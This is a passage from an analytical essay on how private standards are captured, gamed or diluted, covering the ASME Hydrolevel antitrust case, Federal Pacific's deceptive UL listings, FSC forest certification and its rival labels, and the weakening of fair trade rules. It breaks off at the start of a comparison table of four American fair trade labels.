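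Blackmun (1982), in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.*, describes how McDonnell & Miller responded. One of its vice presidents, John James, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurer, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed the letter, and ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, as was their routine. Hardin treated his answer as "unofficial", which meant he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the answer without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery.

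The answer said that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This did not follow from the code. As the appeals court noted, a device with a time delay could still cut off the fuel in time if it was placed high enough. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen could now tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed to meet a code that 46 states had adopted.

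Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James chaired the subcommittee. In June 1972, more than thirteen months after the original answer, ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the affair in 1974, ASME investigated, did not discover that James had helped to write the inquiry, and praised him for being forthright. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

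McDonnell & Miller's parent company and Hardin's employer settled, leaving ASME as the only defendant. ASME argued that it should not pay for the acts of volunteers who had served their employers' interests rather than its own. The Supreme Court held in May 1982 that a standards body is liable for antitrust violations by people who act with its apparent authority, meaning that outsiders would reasonably take them to be speaking for it. Blackmun reasoned that the letter did its damage because of ASME's reputation, and that only ASME could take systematic steps to stop such abuse. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would benefit from knowing as little as possible about what its committees did.

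Justice Powell, dissenting with two others, thought this unfair to a nonprofit body that had gained nothing from the fraud. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and one dishonest answer could now make the whole organisation liable for triple damages. The majority noted, however, that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by health or safety considerations, so the ruling does not make a standards body liable every time an honest interpretation hurts a company's sales.

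Congress later moved partway toward Powell's position. As Baron and colleagues explain, a 2004 law protects standards bodies from triple damages and requires courts to judge their conduct under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harm. To qualify, a body must use procedures that include openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. This gives standards bodies a financial reason to adopt such safeguards, though the law does not define how much balance is enough.

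Hydrolevel's case fits the definition of capture better than Carlon's. The code was clearly meant to prevent boiler accidents, and a device that cut off the fuel in time served that purpose. McDonnell & Miller nevertheless arranged for the code to be interpreted against such devices. The text of the code never changed, but Carpenter and Moss's definition also covers how a rule is applied. The shift was still narrow, since it concerned one feature of one device, and ASME formally corrected it.

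### A sound rule and a dishonest test

Federal Pacific Electric sold circuit breakers that went into millions of American homes. A breaker should cut the current before an overloaded wire overheats. UL's standard required this, and Federal Pacific's breakers carried UL's mark. In 1980 Reliance Electric, which had bought the company the year before, disclosed that Federal Pacific had obtained many of its UL listings by deceptive means. In a later class action, a New Jersey court found that the company had knowingly sold breakers under the UL label without the tests to justify it.

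Federal Pacific's case was gaming, because nobody had weakened the standard or bent its interpretation. The company's customers may have been in more danger than anyone who bought steel conduit, but a better committee would not have helped them, because its rule was already sound. Only better testing could have protected them. UL could have picked its own samples, kept control of the equipment, and bought breakers from shops to retest. The breakers stayed on the market for years despite UL's follow-up inspections.

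The harm is also hard to measure. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household products, closed its own investigation in 1983 without establishing how large the risk was. It said finding out would cost several million dollars.

### What the consensus rules would have stopped

ANSI requires the standards developers it accredits to follow procedures it calls due process. They must let anyone with a direct interest take part, seek a balance of interests, publish drafts for comment, try to resolve objections, answer them in writing, and provide a way to appeal. According to Baron and colleagues, ANSI decided in 1974 that no interest group, such as producers or users, should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee for safety standards. In 1983 it stopped checking this unless someone complained that one interest dominated. The 2019 edition of its requirements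 kept the one-third figure as a "historical" criterion and required developers to recruit from missing groups.

Openness would have helped Hydrolevel, which could have objected before any customer saw the letter if ASME had published the inquiry and the draft answer with their authors' names. But openness caused the problem in the conduit case, where Allied could pack the meeting because almost anyone could join the association, wait 30 days and vote. Carlon's lawyer called this a loophole that the steel companies "drove a truck through".

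The one-third rule might not have closed this gap, because it applied to committees and Carlon had already won in committee. Even if the rule had applied at the meeting, the 230 recruits would have been under the limit, with 29 per cent of the 784 votes. Steel interests among the existing members might have pushed the total over a third, but someone would have had to count them, and it is unclear how to classify recruits such as a sales director's wife. A cap on votes from any one company and its associates would have been more useful. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has a similar rule for the committee that nominates its leaders. It picks the members by lot and, if more than two have the same affiliation, replaces the extra ones.

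ANSI also has a rule against dominance, which it defines as the use of superior leverage, strength or representation to shut out fair consideration of other views. The Boston meeting fits that definition well. But the rule is vaguer than a quota, and at the Supreme Court several justices worried about where the line would fall. When Chief Justice Rehnquist asked Carlon's lawyer for the cutoff, the lawyer said there would probably have been no lawsuit if Allied had brought ten people instead of its usual five. He also thought that phoning existing members and urging them to attend would probably have been acceptable. Companies therefore have no clear rule in advance, though Allied should have easily recognised that 155 paid-for votes were excessive.

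Written objections and replies would have exposed the faulty reasoning in Hardin's letter. In Allied, the steel companies had a safety argument, and the two federal agencies said in their brief that giving a standards body accurate technical information about a competitor's product would generally be lawful. A duty to give reasons would have pushed the companies towards persuading members with such information. But silent members could still have voted no unless the association had also refused to count votes without reasons.

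Both companies complained, and neither got an adequate remedy. Carlon appealed to the association's Standards Council and its board of directors, then asked for an interim amendment, and lost each time. The jury found that the appeal was "full and effective", and the directors cited unresolved doubts about safety, so the appeals may have worked properly even though Carlon lost. Hydrolevel's complaint went to a subcommittee whose chairman had caused the problem. Such a complaint needs judges from outside the committee, and any correction has to reach the customers who heard the original accusation.

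### Who can afford to attend

Formal balance also costs money. Committee work takes travel, staff time and technical knowledge, which manufacturers can treat as a business expense but consumer groups must pay for from small budgets. In 1978 staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) concluded that when consumer groups were absent, standards bodies often presumed that officials, engineers or academics could represent consumers. The staff's 1983 report added that quotas seldom covered the working groups that drafted the text, so a balanced committee might vote on a document that only manufacturers had written. Critics now make a similar complaint about European committees on AI standards.

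In 1978 the FTC staff proposed giving everyone an equal opportunity to take part at every stage of setting a standard. Industry fought the plan, ANSI sued, and the 1983 report called only for notice, a right to complain and a written reply. Some bodies have instead tried to widen participation by paying for it. The Internet Society funds people from developing countries to take part in the Internet Engineering Task Force.

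Firms can reasonably reply that they know the most about their products and have the strongest reason to look for faults in their competitors' products. Justice Scalia raised a version of this argument with Carlon's lawyer when he spoke of "harnessing the power of greed" to keep unsafe products off the market. Standards bodies also need manufacturers to follow their rules. The International Association for Testing Materials had no legal power to enforce its standards, and in 1898 it decided to divide its technical committees almost equally between producers and consumers so that both would accept the results.

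This is a good reason to let firms give evidence, since a committee without them would do worse on many technical questions, but it is a much weaker reason to let them win votes by bringing more people. Allied's knowledge of how plastic burns would have been just as useful if the company had sent one engineer to Boston instead of 155 people. Carlon's lawyer asked the Court whether a product's fate should depend on "which company has enough money to bring enough people".

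Antitrust law discourages firms from capturing a standard mainly when doing so hurts a competitor. The FTC's 1978 report distinguished control by a dominant firm or group from control by an industry as a whole. Carlon and Hydrolevel were victims of dominant firms, and each had lost enough sales to make a lawsuit worthwhile. If all the manufacturers of a product agree on a standard that is too lax, none of them loses sales to the others. The people the standard harms may never learn that the committee considered a stricter limit, and they would have trouble proving what difference that limit would have made.

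## Competition between labels in forestry

A firm doesn't need to take over a standard it dislikes if customers will accept a different one. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) gives environmental and social groups enough votes to keep timber companies from taking over its rules. Many companies and landowners responded by writing their own rules, and shops now sell wood under several labels that most customers can't tell apart.

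### From boycotts to a label

In the 1980s, television and conservation campaigns made the destruction of tropical forests a public issue in rich countries. Foresters also had reason to worry. A 1989 report for the International Tropical Timber Organization, an intergovernmental body, called the area of tropical moist forest under sustainable timber management "negligible". Synnott (2005) quotes the report in *Some notes on the early years of FSC*. Synnott, who later became the first director of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), also recalls a logging company manager in Bolivia explaining his idea of sustained yield in 1991. The manager planned to cut the best mahogany within five years, close the sawmill, and earn a steady return on the profits in the bank.

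Governments tried and failed to agree on a forest convention, and the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio produced only a non-binding statement of principles. Bass and Guéneau (2005) write in *Global Forest Governance* that developed countries regarded forests as a global heritage that needed international protection, while developing countries regarded them as national resources on which their growth partly depended. The Netherlands and Austria were ready to ban tropical timber unilaterally, but importing countries that considered bans faced the threat of trade sanctions.

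Environmental groups had meanwhile called for boycotts. The political scientist Benjamin Cashore, in *Sustainable Businesses in the Global Era*, points out that boycotts didn't distinguish responsible from irresponsible forestry and encouraged owners to convert forests to other uses. An owner who cannot sell timber may clear the land and grow something else. But the threat of a boycott alarmed retailers, who had no credible way to show that their wood came from well-managed forests. Some manufacturers had labeled their own products sustainable, and Synnott thinks these labels mainly showed how useless such claims were without outside checks.

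B&Q, a British home improvement chain, announced a timber buying policy in August 1991. That year the conservation organisation WWF also helped set up the first "buyers' group", whose member companies promised to favour wood from well-managed forests and, once FSC existed, FSC-certified wood. FSC therefore had potential customers before it had a standard. After several years of consultation, 130 delegates from 26 countries met in Toronto in 1993 for FSC's founding assembly, according to FSC Africa's *History of FSC*.

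### Three chambers and a chain of certificates

Every FSC member belongs to the environmental, social or economic chamber. According to FSC US, each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from the global North and South. FSC's *Voting* requires a motion to win a majority in every chamber and two thirds of the total vote, so any chamber can block a change.

These rules would have defeated the tactic the steel companies used against plastic conduit in 1980. A timber company that recruited 230 new members would not increase the economic chamber's third of the vote, though it could help that chamber block reforms the other two wanted. The equal split between North and South guarantees votes but not attendance, and Bass and Guéneau found African members under-represented. FSC excluded governments, partly to avoid trouble with trade law and partly because its founders associated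 governments with weak compromises.

FSC's general principles apply to all forests, and national working groups turn them into detailed local standards. A certifier that FSC has accredited then sends auditors to inspect the forest and the company's records. If the forest passes, its owner can sell certified logs. The sawmill, the furniture maker and any trader who owns the wood in between each need a separate "chain of custody" certificate to sell the wood or products made from it as certified. The label on a finished chair therefore depends on an audit of the forest and audits of several businesses whose staff may never have seen the forest. According to FSC, a wooden spatula became the first product to carry its label, in 1996 or 1997.

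### Pressure on the shops

In the best-known American campaign, the Rainforest Action Network organised protests against Home Depot, then the world's largest lumber retailer. In August 1999 Home Depot promised to stop selling wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002 and to give preference to certified wood.

Campaigners had far more influence over Home Depot than over a remote logging company, because Home Depot had shops to picket and a name customers knew. Once it gave in, its buyers could demand the same of hundreds of suppliers. Campaigners only had to convince managers that a reputation for selling ancient rainforest would hurt the company more than a new purchasing policy would, even if few shoppers asked for certified planks.

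Bass and Guéneau report that complying usually gave suppliers access to a market but earned them a higher price only in some areas. A sawmill that joined FSC only to keep a large customer therefore had a strong reason to look for a cheaper certificate that the same customer would accept.

### Cashore's argument and the record

Cashore calls systems like FSC "non-state market-driven governance". He set out the idea in *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002), which uses the distinction between pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy. He and his co-authors later described how such a system might grow. The argument has roughly five premises:

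1. No government orders firms to follow the rules, so the system needs another source of authority.
2. Audiences in and around the supply chain supply that authority, and they grant or withhold it for different reasons.
3. Firms will not join if the rules put them at a serious disadvantage, and environmental groups will not support rules too weak to solve the problem.
4. If the system refuses to relax its rules for firms with higher costs, it stays small, and those firms may create rivals.
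5. A system that survives this stage can gain general acceptance, so that businesses and campaigners both treat it as the proper place to settle disputes.

Governments can strongly influence a forestry label's legitimacy as buyers of wood and owners of forests, even when they don't legally require firms to join. The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia decided in 2001 to buy only FSC-certified timber. In October 2025, Panama's environment minister announced that all the country's state forests would become certified (Robinson, 2025, *FSC General Assembly 2025*). Neither government compelled private firms to join.

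The geography of certification supports the idea that authority comes from customers. Bass and Guéneau observed that only large companies exporting most of their output to environmentally conscious countries volunteered for certification. Timber for Brazil's home market or for China was largely unaffected. By 2005 more than half of FSC's certified area was in Europe, and none was in the Congo Basin. But part of this pattern may also be explained by how much easier it is to certify forests in rich countries, which tend to have clear owners, good records and trained staff. FSC might have grown fastest there even if customers everywhere had cared equally.

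Cashore's best example of rules that were too strict comes from Canada. In *How to Design Effective Non-State Certification Systems to Harness Markets* (2015), he writes that leading forest companies in British Columbia and the Maritime provinces stopped supporting FSC after it made its standards much tougher than local law, which was already demanding. He gives no figures for the cost of the tougher rules, and he is interpreting the case in support of his own theory. But the companies' choice makes sense, because Canada had a rival standard and they could leave FSC and still be certified.

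Cashore notes that the first firms to join the FSC were already close to its standards, so auditors certified large areas where very little changed. He advised rewarding these firms anyway and using their support to draw in worse performers later. An environmental group might reasonably object that the worse performers may never join.

The timing of the rival labels fits his theory less well. *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development* (Levin, Cashore and Koppell, 2009) presents rivals as a possible result of a system's refusal to lower its standards. But the American industry launched its own programme in 1994, a year after the Toronto assembly and before FSC's label had appeared on any product, without waiting to see whether FSC would compromise. Bass and Guéneau attribute the rival programmes to a fear that environmentalists would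 impose overly strict or irrelevant rules. This suggests that companies cared about who wrote the rules as well as what compliance would cost.

### The industry's labels

The American Forest & Paper Association, a trade body, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994. In 1999 European forest owners, many of them families with small holdings, launched the Pan-European Forest Certification scheme. It later became the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which endorses national schemes that meet its requirements instead of applying one set of principles everywhere. PEFC now endorses SFI.

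Small owners complained, with reason, that FSC audits took a larger share of their income, since part of the cost of an audit is the same whatever the size of the forest. FSC set up a programme for them, but in 2005 most of its certificate holders were still large companies or community groups whose certification was paid for by donors.

Over time the schemes became more alike in organisation. SFI started as a set of commitments, with companies reporting on their own compliance. It later added audits by outside certifiers, a label, and a way to trace wood through the supply chain. Its board now has equal environmental, social and economic sections, much like FSC's chambers. FSC also changed, by allowing a "Mix" label on products that combine certified wood with wood that has passed only a lighter check. It is hard to prove that competition caused each change, but a retailer under attack from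 campaigners would want a label backed by outside audits and tracing.

The forest rules themselves converged less. According to Bass and Guéneau, FSC's supporters favour high performance standards, while the other programmes emphasise flexible, procedural ones. A performance standard might forbid logging within a set distance of a stream, whereas a procedural one might require the company to have a plan for protecting streams. Procedural standards can suit a varied landscape better, but a company can satisfy them with a mediocre plan. In *Governing through markets*, Cashore, Auld and Newsom (2004) compared the contest in British Columbia, the United States, Germany, Britain and Sweden and found that its course varied by region.

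The programmes also competed to certify the largest area. The industry group Textile Exchange estimates that in 2024 PEFC covered about 7.3 per cent of the world's forests, roughly half of it through SFI, and FSC covered about 3.9 per cent. About 1.5 per cent was certified under both. Area is a poor measure of success, because a million hectares of well-run Swedish forest count as much as a million hectares where certification stopped illegal logging, and the Swedish forest is much easier to certify.

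### Disputes with FSC's own supporters

FSC has not gained the general acceptance described at the end of Cashore's argument. It lost some Canadian companies because its rules were too strict, and later lost environmental groups that thought the rules were too weak or too poorly enforced.

Greenpeace International, a founding member of FSC, announced in March 2018 that it would not renew its membership. Its statement, Greenpeace International (2018), was milder than much of the coverage. Greenpeace said that FSC certification could protect forests and people when auditors applied it well, but that FSC did not apply it consistently, especially in countries with weak governance. It wanted certification schemes to publish assessment reports and maps of logging areas. It still advised companies that needed new wood to buy fully FSC-certified material and do further checks themselves, and it let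 national offices remain members.

FSC (2018) replied that many other environmental organisations still helped shape its policies, and that protecting forests also required managing them responsibly. The two sides disagreed about aims as well as performance. Greenpeace had complained that FSC was becoming a "tool for forestry and timber extraction", according to the news report *Greenpeace leaves sustainable wood certification group* (2018). FSC denied that it allowed deforestation but said harvesting was part of its core mandate. Better audits could satisfy critics who want well-run logging, but not those who want no logging in the last intact forests.

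Other critics focused on wood from countries where the law is weak. In 2020 the British investigative group Earthsight reported that illegally cut Ukrainian beech in IKEA chairs had carried FSC certification. Ukrainian state inspectors had noted in 2018 that one state forestry enterprise was issuing illegal permits to log in spring, when the law restricts felling, and the practice continued for two more years. According to Mongabay's *Ikea using illegally sourced wood from Ukraine, campaigners say* (2020), IKEA responded by asking FSC to audit its supply chain. Earthsight's *Flatpacked Forests FAQ* (2020) reproduces a reply in which FSC said it was fully aware of the corruption in Ukraine. If FSC knew that officials took bribes, it had all the more reason not to rely on their permits.

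Earthsight made similar allegations about Russian wood in 2021 and complained that much of its evidence came from public sources that annual auditors could also have read. FSC said it had suspended sales of wood from the region, according to Dezeen's *IKEA Sundvik furniture allegedly made from illegal Russian wood*. When Earthsight later asked why a company had kept its certificate after a federal authority suspended its logging rights, FSC replied that the decision belonged to the certifier, Imaflora. Certifiers do make these decisions, but that does little to reassure people who bought the wood because of FSC's name.

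In October 2021, 33 organisations signed Earthsight's open letter *The urgent need for immediate structural reform at FSC* (2021). They objected that certifiers depend on fees from the companies they audit and can also vote on FSC's standards. They added that the suspect wood they found in Europe and the United States increasingly came from FSC-certified sources or companies. Such cases cannot show how often FSC fails, because investigators seek out problems and FSC-certified wood has a large share of those markets. The signatories did not recommend switching labels. They thought PEFC had similar or worse weaknesses but did not accept this as an excuse for FSC.

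### A veto on tracing wood

At its general assembly in Bali in October 2022, FSC's members voted on a motion for mandatory tracing, which would have made it harder to sell uncertified wood as certified. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* reports that the motion won 74 per cent of the total vote but failed because 54 per cent of the economic chamber opposed it. The same chamber blocked a motion to stop companies from advertising a chain of custody certificate if they handled no certified wood.

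A third defeated motion, on reforming FSC's internal culture, won only 52 per cent overall, so it would have failed the two-thirds rule even without the industry veto that Earthsight blames. The veto also protected FSC's critics when the environmental and social chambers rejected a proposal, supported by most industry members, that would have let FSC expel members for denigrating it.

Phil Guillery, FSC's director of system integrity until 2021, later explained that without tracing, a company could buy a small amount of certified wood and sell much more under the label, because auditors checked that its supplier had a certificate but not that the volumes matched. In an interview with Holst in *Former FSC Integrity Director*, published in October 2025, he estimated that 20 to 30 per cent of FSC claims had been false, and said he had seen nothing to suggest that the share had since fallen.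 He recalled that nearly all the FSC claims on snowboards in Europe and the United States had turned out to be false.

FSC (2025) called the estimate outdated and said it lacked verified evidence. It pointed out that it had uncovered the fraud in paulownia, the wood in the snowboards, and had blocked several companies. A second check in 2022 found only one company making false claims. Guillery knew the system from the inside, but he did not explain how he reached his figure, and his interviewer worked for Preferred by Nature, a certifier with an interest in how FSC changes. FSC offered no estimate for the system as a whole. The true share may be well below 20 per cent, but FSC cannot reliably estimate it without matching volumes across all its certificate holders.

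Later that month, members meeting in Panama voted for a plan to record every sale of certified material and have the buyer confirm it, with a target date of 2030. According to Robinson, who runs a certification company, the motion came from Kingfisher. Kingfisher owns B&Q, whose buying policy had helped to create demand for certified wood 34 years earlier. Retailers sit in the same economic chamber as their suppliers but have more to lose if the label is discredited. For many suppliers, the plan would mainly mean extra paperwork.

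### Certificates under European law

The European Union's deforestation regulation, adopted in 2023, requires importers of wood and several other commodities to identify the land where the goods were produced and to check that the goods are legal and free of recent deforestation. Importers may use a certificate as supplementary information in assessing risk, but it does not replace these checks or remove their responsibility. The EU has postponed the start of these requirements more than once.

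Earthsight had campaigned against giving certificates any formal role, arguing that FSC required less than existing timber law. If importers must collect the evidence anyway, a certificate helps them most when it comes with good records of where the wood grew. The regulation may therefore do more to improve tracing than three decades of competition between labels did. FSC still hopes for more recognition. A motion at the Panama assembly called for it to promote certification as proof that companies comply with laws around the world.

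### Higher standards or an easier badge

The best argument for competition is that some owners would never have joined FSC, and without SFI or PEFC they would probably have had no outside audit at all. Bass and Guéneau judged the rival schemes less restrictive than FSC but thought they had still brought structure and written rules to forest management. *Multi-Interest Self-Governance through Global Product Certification Programs* (2006), which concentrates on forestry, suggests that certification programmes had surprisingly large effects on how companies worked. It is harder to determine whether the forests themselves benefited.

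FSC certification has also kept some value that rival labels lack. According to Textile Exchange, more than a third of FSC-certified area also has a PEFC certificate. Forest owners would have little reason to pay for both if every customer accepted PEFC.

The evidence that firms prefer an easier label is that the Canadian companies left FSC when it became more demanding. PEFC now covers nearly twice FSC's area. Most shoppers are in no position to object. In November 2026 PEFC's British arm withdrew a claim that its certification "proves" wood comes from sustainably managed forests and other controlled sources. Friends of the Earth had complained to the advertising regulator about certified Malaysian timber. PEFC told Speare-Cole (2026, *Tree-mendous defeat for greenwashing*) that it was clarifying its wording and did not accept the allegations. The regulator settled the matter informally,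 so it made no finding about the forests.

It is less clear that competition made FSC lower its own standards. In the most striking change, members meeting in Bali voted to move the cut-off for admitting plantations on land cleared of natural forest from 1994 to 2020. Pulp and paper companies had lobbied for this for years, and the Rainforest Action Network warned that it could let in companies responsible for vast clearances in Indonesia. Yet 90 per cent of the environmental chamber voted in favour, a larger share than in the economic chamber, so industry did not outvote environmentalists. Supporters hoped that companies wanting a certificate would have to compensate communities and repair past damage, which depends on enforcement.

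Competition probably raised requirements for companies that would otherwise have had none, but also made it harder for FSC to raise its own. Stricter FSC requirements would have protected forests only where owners stayed in the scheme, and from 1994 onwards owners could choose a competing label instead.

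## Dilution of a standard in fair trade

A standard is diluted when its requirements weaken but its name or mark stays the same. Campaigners and farmers' cooperatives created fair trade labelling, and large companies adopted it later. A timber company that disliked the FSC could join a rival label set up by its own industry, but the big coffee and chocolate companies mostly joined the existing fair trade label. This gave them a reason to want easier terms under a name that shoppers trusted.

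### What the label promised

The first fair trade label, Max Havelaar, began in 1988 under the Dutch development agency Solidaridad. According to The Nation's *The Brawl Over Fair Trade Coffee*, certified coffee from Mexico soon reached Dutch supermarkets. Companies that used the label had to pay a minimum of $1.26 a pound for unroasted coffee, however far the world price fell. They also paid a premium, which the farmers could spend on projects such as wells or schools. The farmers had to belong to a cooperative in which each member had one vote. Buyers were also supposed to advance up to 60 per cent of the payment before the harvest, so that farmers did not have to borrow at ruinous rates.

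Groups in other countries set up similar labels with their own rules. In 1994 several, including the German and British ones, added tea, and from the start they bought it from plantations as well as small farms. Raynolds (2017), in *Fairtrade labour certification*, gives two reasons: landless workers seemed to deserve help as much as small farmers did, and small farms could not grow enough tea to meet demand.

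In 1997 fourteen national labelling organisations founded what is now Fairtrade International to bring their standards together. The Max Havelaar groups and the cooperatives wanted to reserve the label for small farmers, but most of the founders disagreed, including those with the highest sales. They compromised by admitting plantations for tea and bananas while continuing to exclude them for coffee, cocoa, sugar and honey.

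Farmers had no vote in the new organisation at first. By 2002 they held four of the twelve seats on its board, while the national labelling organisations held six and traders held two. Only one of the farmers' four seats was for a representative of hired workers. The national organisations wanted to sell more labelled goods, and they had the votes to pursue this.

### The arrival of large buyers

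The American labelling organisation, TransFair USA, at first required a company to buy at least 5 per cent of its coffee on fair trade terms before it could use the label. It had dropped the rule by 2000, when Starbucks joined while buying less than 1 per cent of its coffee on those terms. Smaller companies that sold only fair trade coffee complained that Starbucks was getting the reputation without the expense. *Where now for fair trade* (Doherty and Davies, 2012) reports that Starbucks came to provide 17 per cent of TransFair's operating income, so TransFair could not easily afford to lose it.

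In 2005 Nestlé obtained the Fairtrade mark in Britain for a single coffee, Partners' Blend. The mark applied only to that product, but campaigners feared that shoppers would think better of the whole company, an effect they call "fairwashing". Cadbury's Dairy Milk and Nestlé's Kit Kat also received the mark in 2009.

The large companies brought in a lot of sales. Doherty and Davies compare Britain, where supermarkets and big brands took up fair trade early, with Italy, which has a similar population but relied mainly on specialist shops. British sales were about fifteen times as high. This comparison doesn't show how much of the extra money reached farmers, but a cooperative gets nothing from a strict standard if it can't find buyers.

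### Jaffee's argument about the text

Daniel Jaffee, a sociologist who has studied fair trade coffee, argues that corporations co-opted the movement, mainly through changes to its written standard. The term "co-optation" usually brings to mind leaders who accept a place in the establishment and moderate their demands. *Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Jaffee and Howard, 2016) develops his argument further.

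A movement that works through certification has to write down what "fair" means, and any company that meets the written rules can then use the mark, whether or not it shares the movement's aims. Large companies have an interest in removing rules that their existing suppliers don't meet. The certifier has reasons to agree, because its income grows with the volume it certifies and it can say that it is helping more people. The certifier TransFair gave farmers and campaigners, who might have objected, no meaningful role in its governance. Each concession lets in more companies that benefit from easy rules, which makes the next concession more likely. The mark looks the same to shoppers as the rules weaken, so companies that still do more than the rules require get little credit for it.

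The Starbucks case fits this argument well. TransFair removed a clause, a large buyer benefited, and by 2011 nearly all the small and medium-sized companies committed to fair trade had dropped TransFair's certification.

The argument is weaker for plantations. Raynolds objects that Jaffee treats plantation certification as a recent concession to corporations, when it began in 1994, years before Starbucks or Nestlé joined. She adds that labour groups have since used their influence to strengthen the plantation rules. But one of the two arguments for admitting plantations in 1994 was already about supplying the market, so her evidence undermines Jaffee's chronology more than his view of the motive.

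The minimum price of $1.26 was not linked to inflation, so it lost value every year from 1988 without any large company having to ask for a cut. Jaffee and Howard calculate that by 2014 the minimum would have had to be $2.70 to be worth as much to farmers as it was at the start. Fairtrade International had raised it several times, but by much less than that. Inflation can therefore weaken a standard that sets a fixed sum of money, even if its wording stays the same.

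### The American departure

On 15 September 2011, Fair Trade USA (formerly TransFair USA) and Fairtrade International announced in a joint statement, reproduced by Global Exchange, that Fair Trade USA would leave the international system at the end of the year. The two had already clashed over clothing factories, which Fair Trade USA wanted to certify quickly. Fairtrade International slowed down after a third of the campaign groups it consulted were highly sceptical.

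Fair Trade USA now planned to certify coffee from plantations and from small farmers who did not belong to cooperatives. Its first pilot projects involved independent farmers in Colombia and Costa Rica and an estate in Brazil with 75 to 110 workers. Fair Trade USA kept Fairtrade International's minimum prices and premiums. Whole Foods soon began buying the Brazilian coffee for an espresso blend, and Fair Trade USA's chief executive, Paul Rice, said the premium had paid for dental and eye care for the estate's workers.

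Farmers had no vote on the decision. Their three regional networks, for Latin America, Africa and Asia, co-owned Fairtrade International but had no seats on Fair Trade USA's board. In a joint statement under the name CAN, the networks said that Fair Trade USA had not consulted them and that its decision went against their interests. Merling Preza managed a coffee cooperative in Nicaragua that she had helped Rice found. Grist quoted her as saying of Fair Trade USA, "We participate in advisory committees but not in decision-making."

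Equal Exchange, the oldest fair trade coffee company in the United States, led the opposition. In May 2012 it took out a full-page advertisement in a Vermont newspaper urging Green Mountain Coffee, which it described as Fair Trade USA's largest source of revenue, to withdraw its support. Its petition drew more than 8,000 signatures and the backing of 550 organisations. Green Mountain stayed with Fair Trade USA, but said it would not label coffee from the pilot projects as fair trade until it had evaluated their effects. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, which had founded Fair Trade USA, also opposed the departure in a statement on its website.

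### The case for hired workers

Rice's best argument was that the old rule excluded people who were often poorer than those it helped. "If fair trade continues to [exclude] the poorest of poor," he said, "it's really on moral thin ice." A member of a coffee cooperative usually has some land, while a hired picker may have none.

The rule was also inconsistent. Fair Trade USA complained that the system treated coffee differently from bananas and tea, in an explanation excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Fair Trade USA*. The Center for Global Development's *A Bit of Context on the Fair Trade Kerfuffle* (2011) made the same point from outside the movement. It noted that nearly 200 certified organisations were not based on small farms, compared with 500 that were, and asked whether coffee was really so different.

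The farmers' votes were not a neutral measure of the public interest either, because their cooperatives would have to compete with any plantation that joined. The Latin American network had refused for years to admit workers' representatives. Workers on coffee plantations, who stood to gain, had no vote in either organisation. However, Arturo Rodriguez, the president of the United Farm Workers of America, signed Rice's petition, as did the chief executive of Whole Foods.

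The cooperatives replied that they already had too few buyers. They sold only 30 to 35 per cent of their coffee on fair trade terms and the rest at ordinary commercial rates, so certified plantation coffee might replace theirs. When The Nation asked Rice why he didn't first help the cooperatives sell more, he answered that large companies wanted to keep the plantation beans in their blends, and that a roastmaster should not have to take instructions from "some NGO dude". His answer may be realistic about the coffee business, but it is based on what suits the roasters and has nothing to do with the pickers' poverty.

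Jim Kleinschmit of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy pointed out that many plantation workers come only for the harvest, so a school or clinic paid for by the premium may do little for them. He agreed that these workers needed help but thought it should come under a name other than fair trade.

### How much of the product is fair trade

Fair Trade USA also proposed new rules for products with several ingredients, such as chocolate bars. Just Food reported that, from January 2012, a product would need only 10 per cent certified ingredients to carry an ingredients mark, and 25 per cent to carry the full "Fair Trade Certified" mark. Fair World Project, a campaign of the Organic Consumers Association, objected that the labels would mislead shoppers. Its director, Dana Geffner, told Common Dreams (2011) that consumers needed to trust that fair trade labels were "true to the content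 of the product".

A spokesperson for Fair Trade USA replied, in FoodNavigator-USA's *Fair Trade USA reacts to criticism with labeling policy review*, that Fairtrade International's own minimum was only 20 per cent. That was correct, but the reply left out that the international rules also required manufacturers to use the certified version of every ingredient that was available in one. A chocolate bar with certified cocoa could not contain ordinary sugar if certified sugar was on the market. Fair Trade USA's proposal would have allowed uncertified ingredients in some such cases, in the hope that manufacturers would switch later.

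After the complaints, Fair Trade USA backed down on the percentages. One Green Planet's *Fair Trade USA Updates Multiple Ingredients Policy and Redesigns Label* describes the revised policy, which reserved the full mark for products with 100 per cent certified ingredients and required at least 20 per cent for a separate "ingredients" mark. Fair Trade USA said it had kept the rule about available ingredients. Jaffee and Howard later found that it applied the rule only to coffee, tea, cocoa and quinoa.

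The soap manufacturer Dr. Bronner's had complained to the American advertising industry's self-regulatory system about the seal for products with several ingredients. It lost at first but won on appeal. The appeal panel found that a seal on the front of a package implied that a significant part of the product was fair trade, and that asterisks in the ingredients list on the back did not correct that impression (NARB 2012). The panel recommended stating the percentage by weight, and Fair Trade USA said it intended to do so. Even a separate ingredients mark may not help much. Jaffee and Howard cite a 2013 survey of about 1,000 Americans in which most people saw no difference between the full seals and the versions for a single ingredient.

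### Four American labels

Fair Trade USA had no rival label in the American market until 2006, when the Swiss label Fair for Life arrived. In 2012 Fairtrade International launched Fairtrade America, and the Latin American farmers' network introduced its Small Producer Symbol. Jaffee and Howard compared the written standards of all four a few years after the split.

| Label | Small farmers' role in governance | Plantations | Minimum certified content for a seal on mixed products | Must use every available certified ingredient |
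|---|---|---|---|---|
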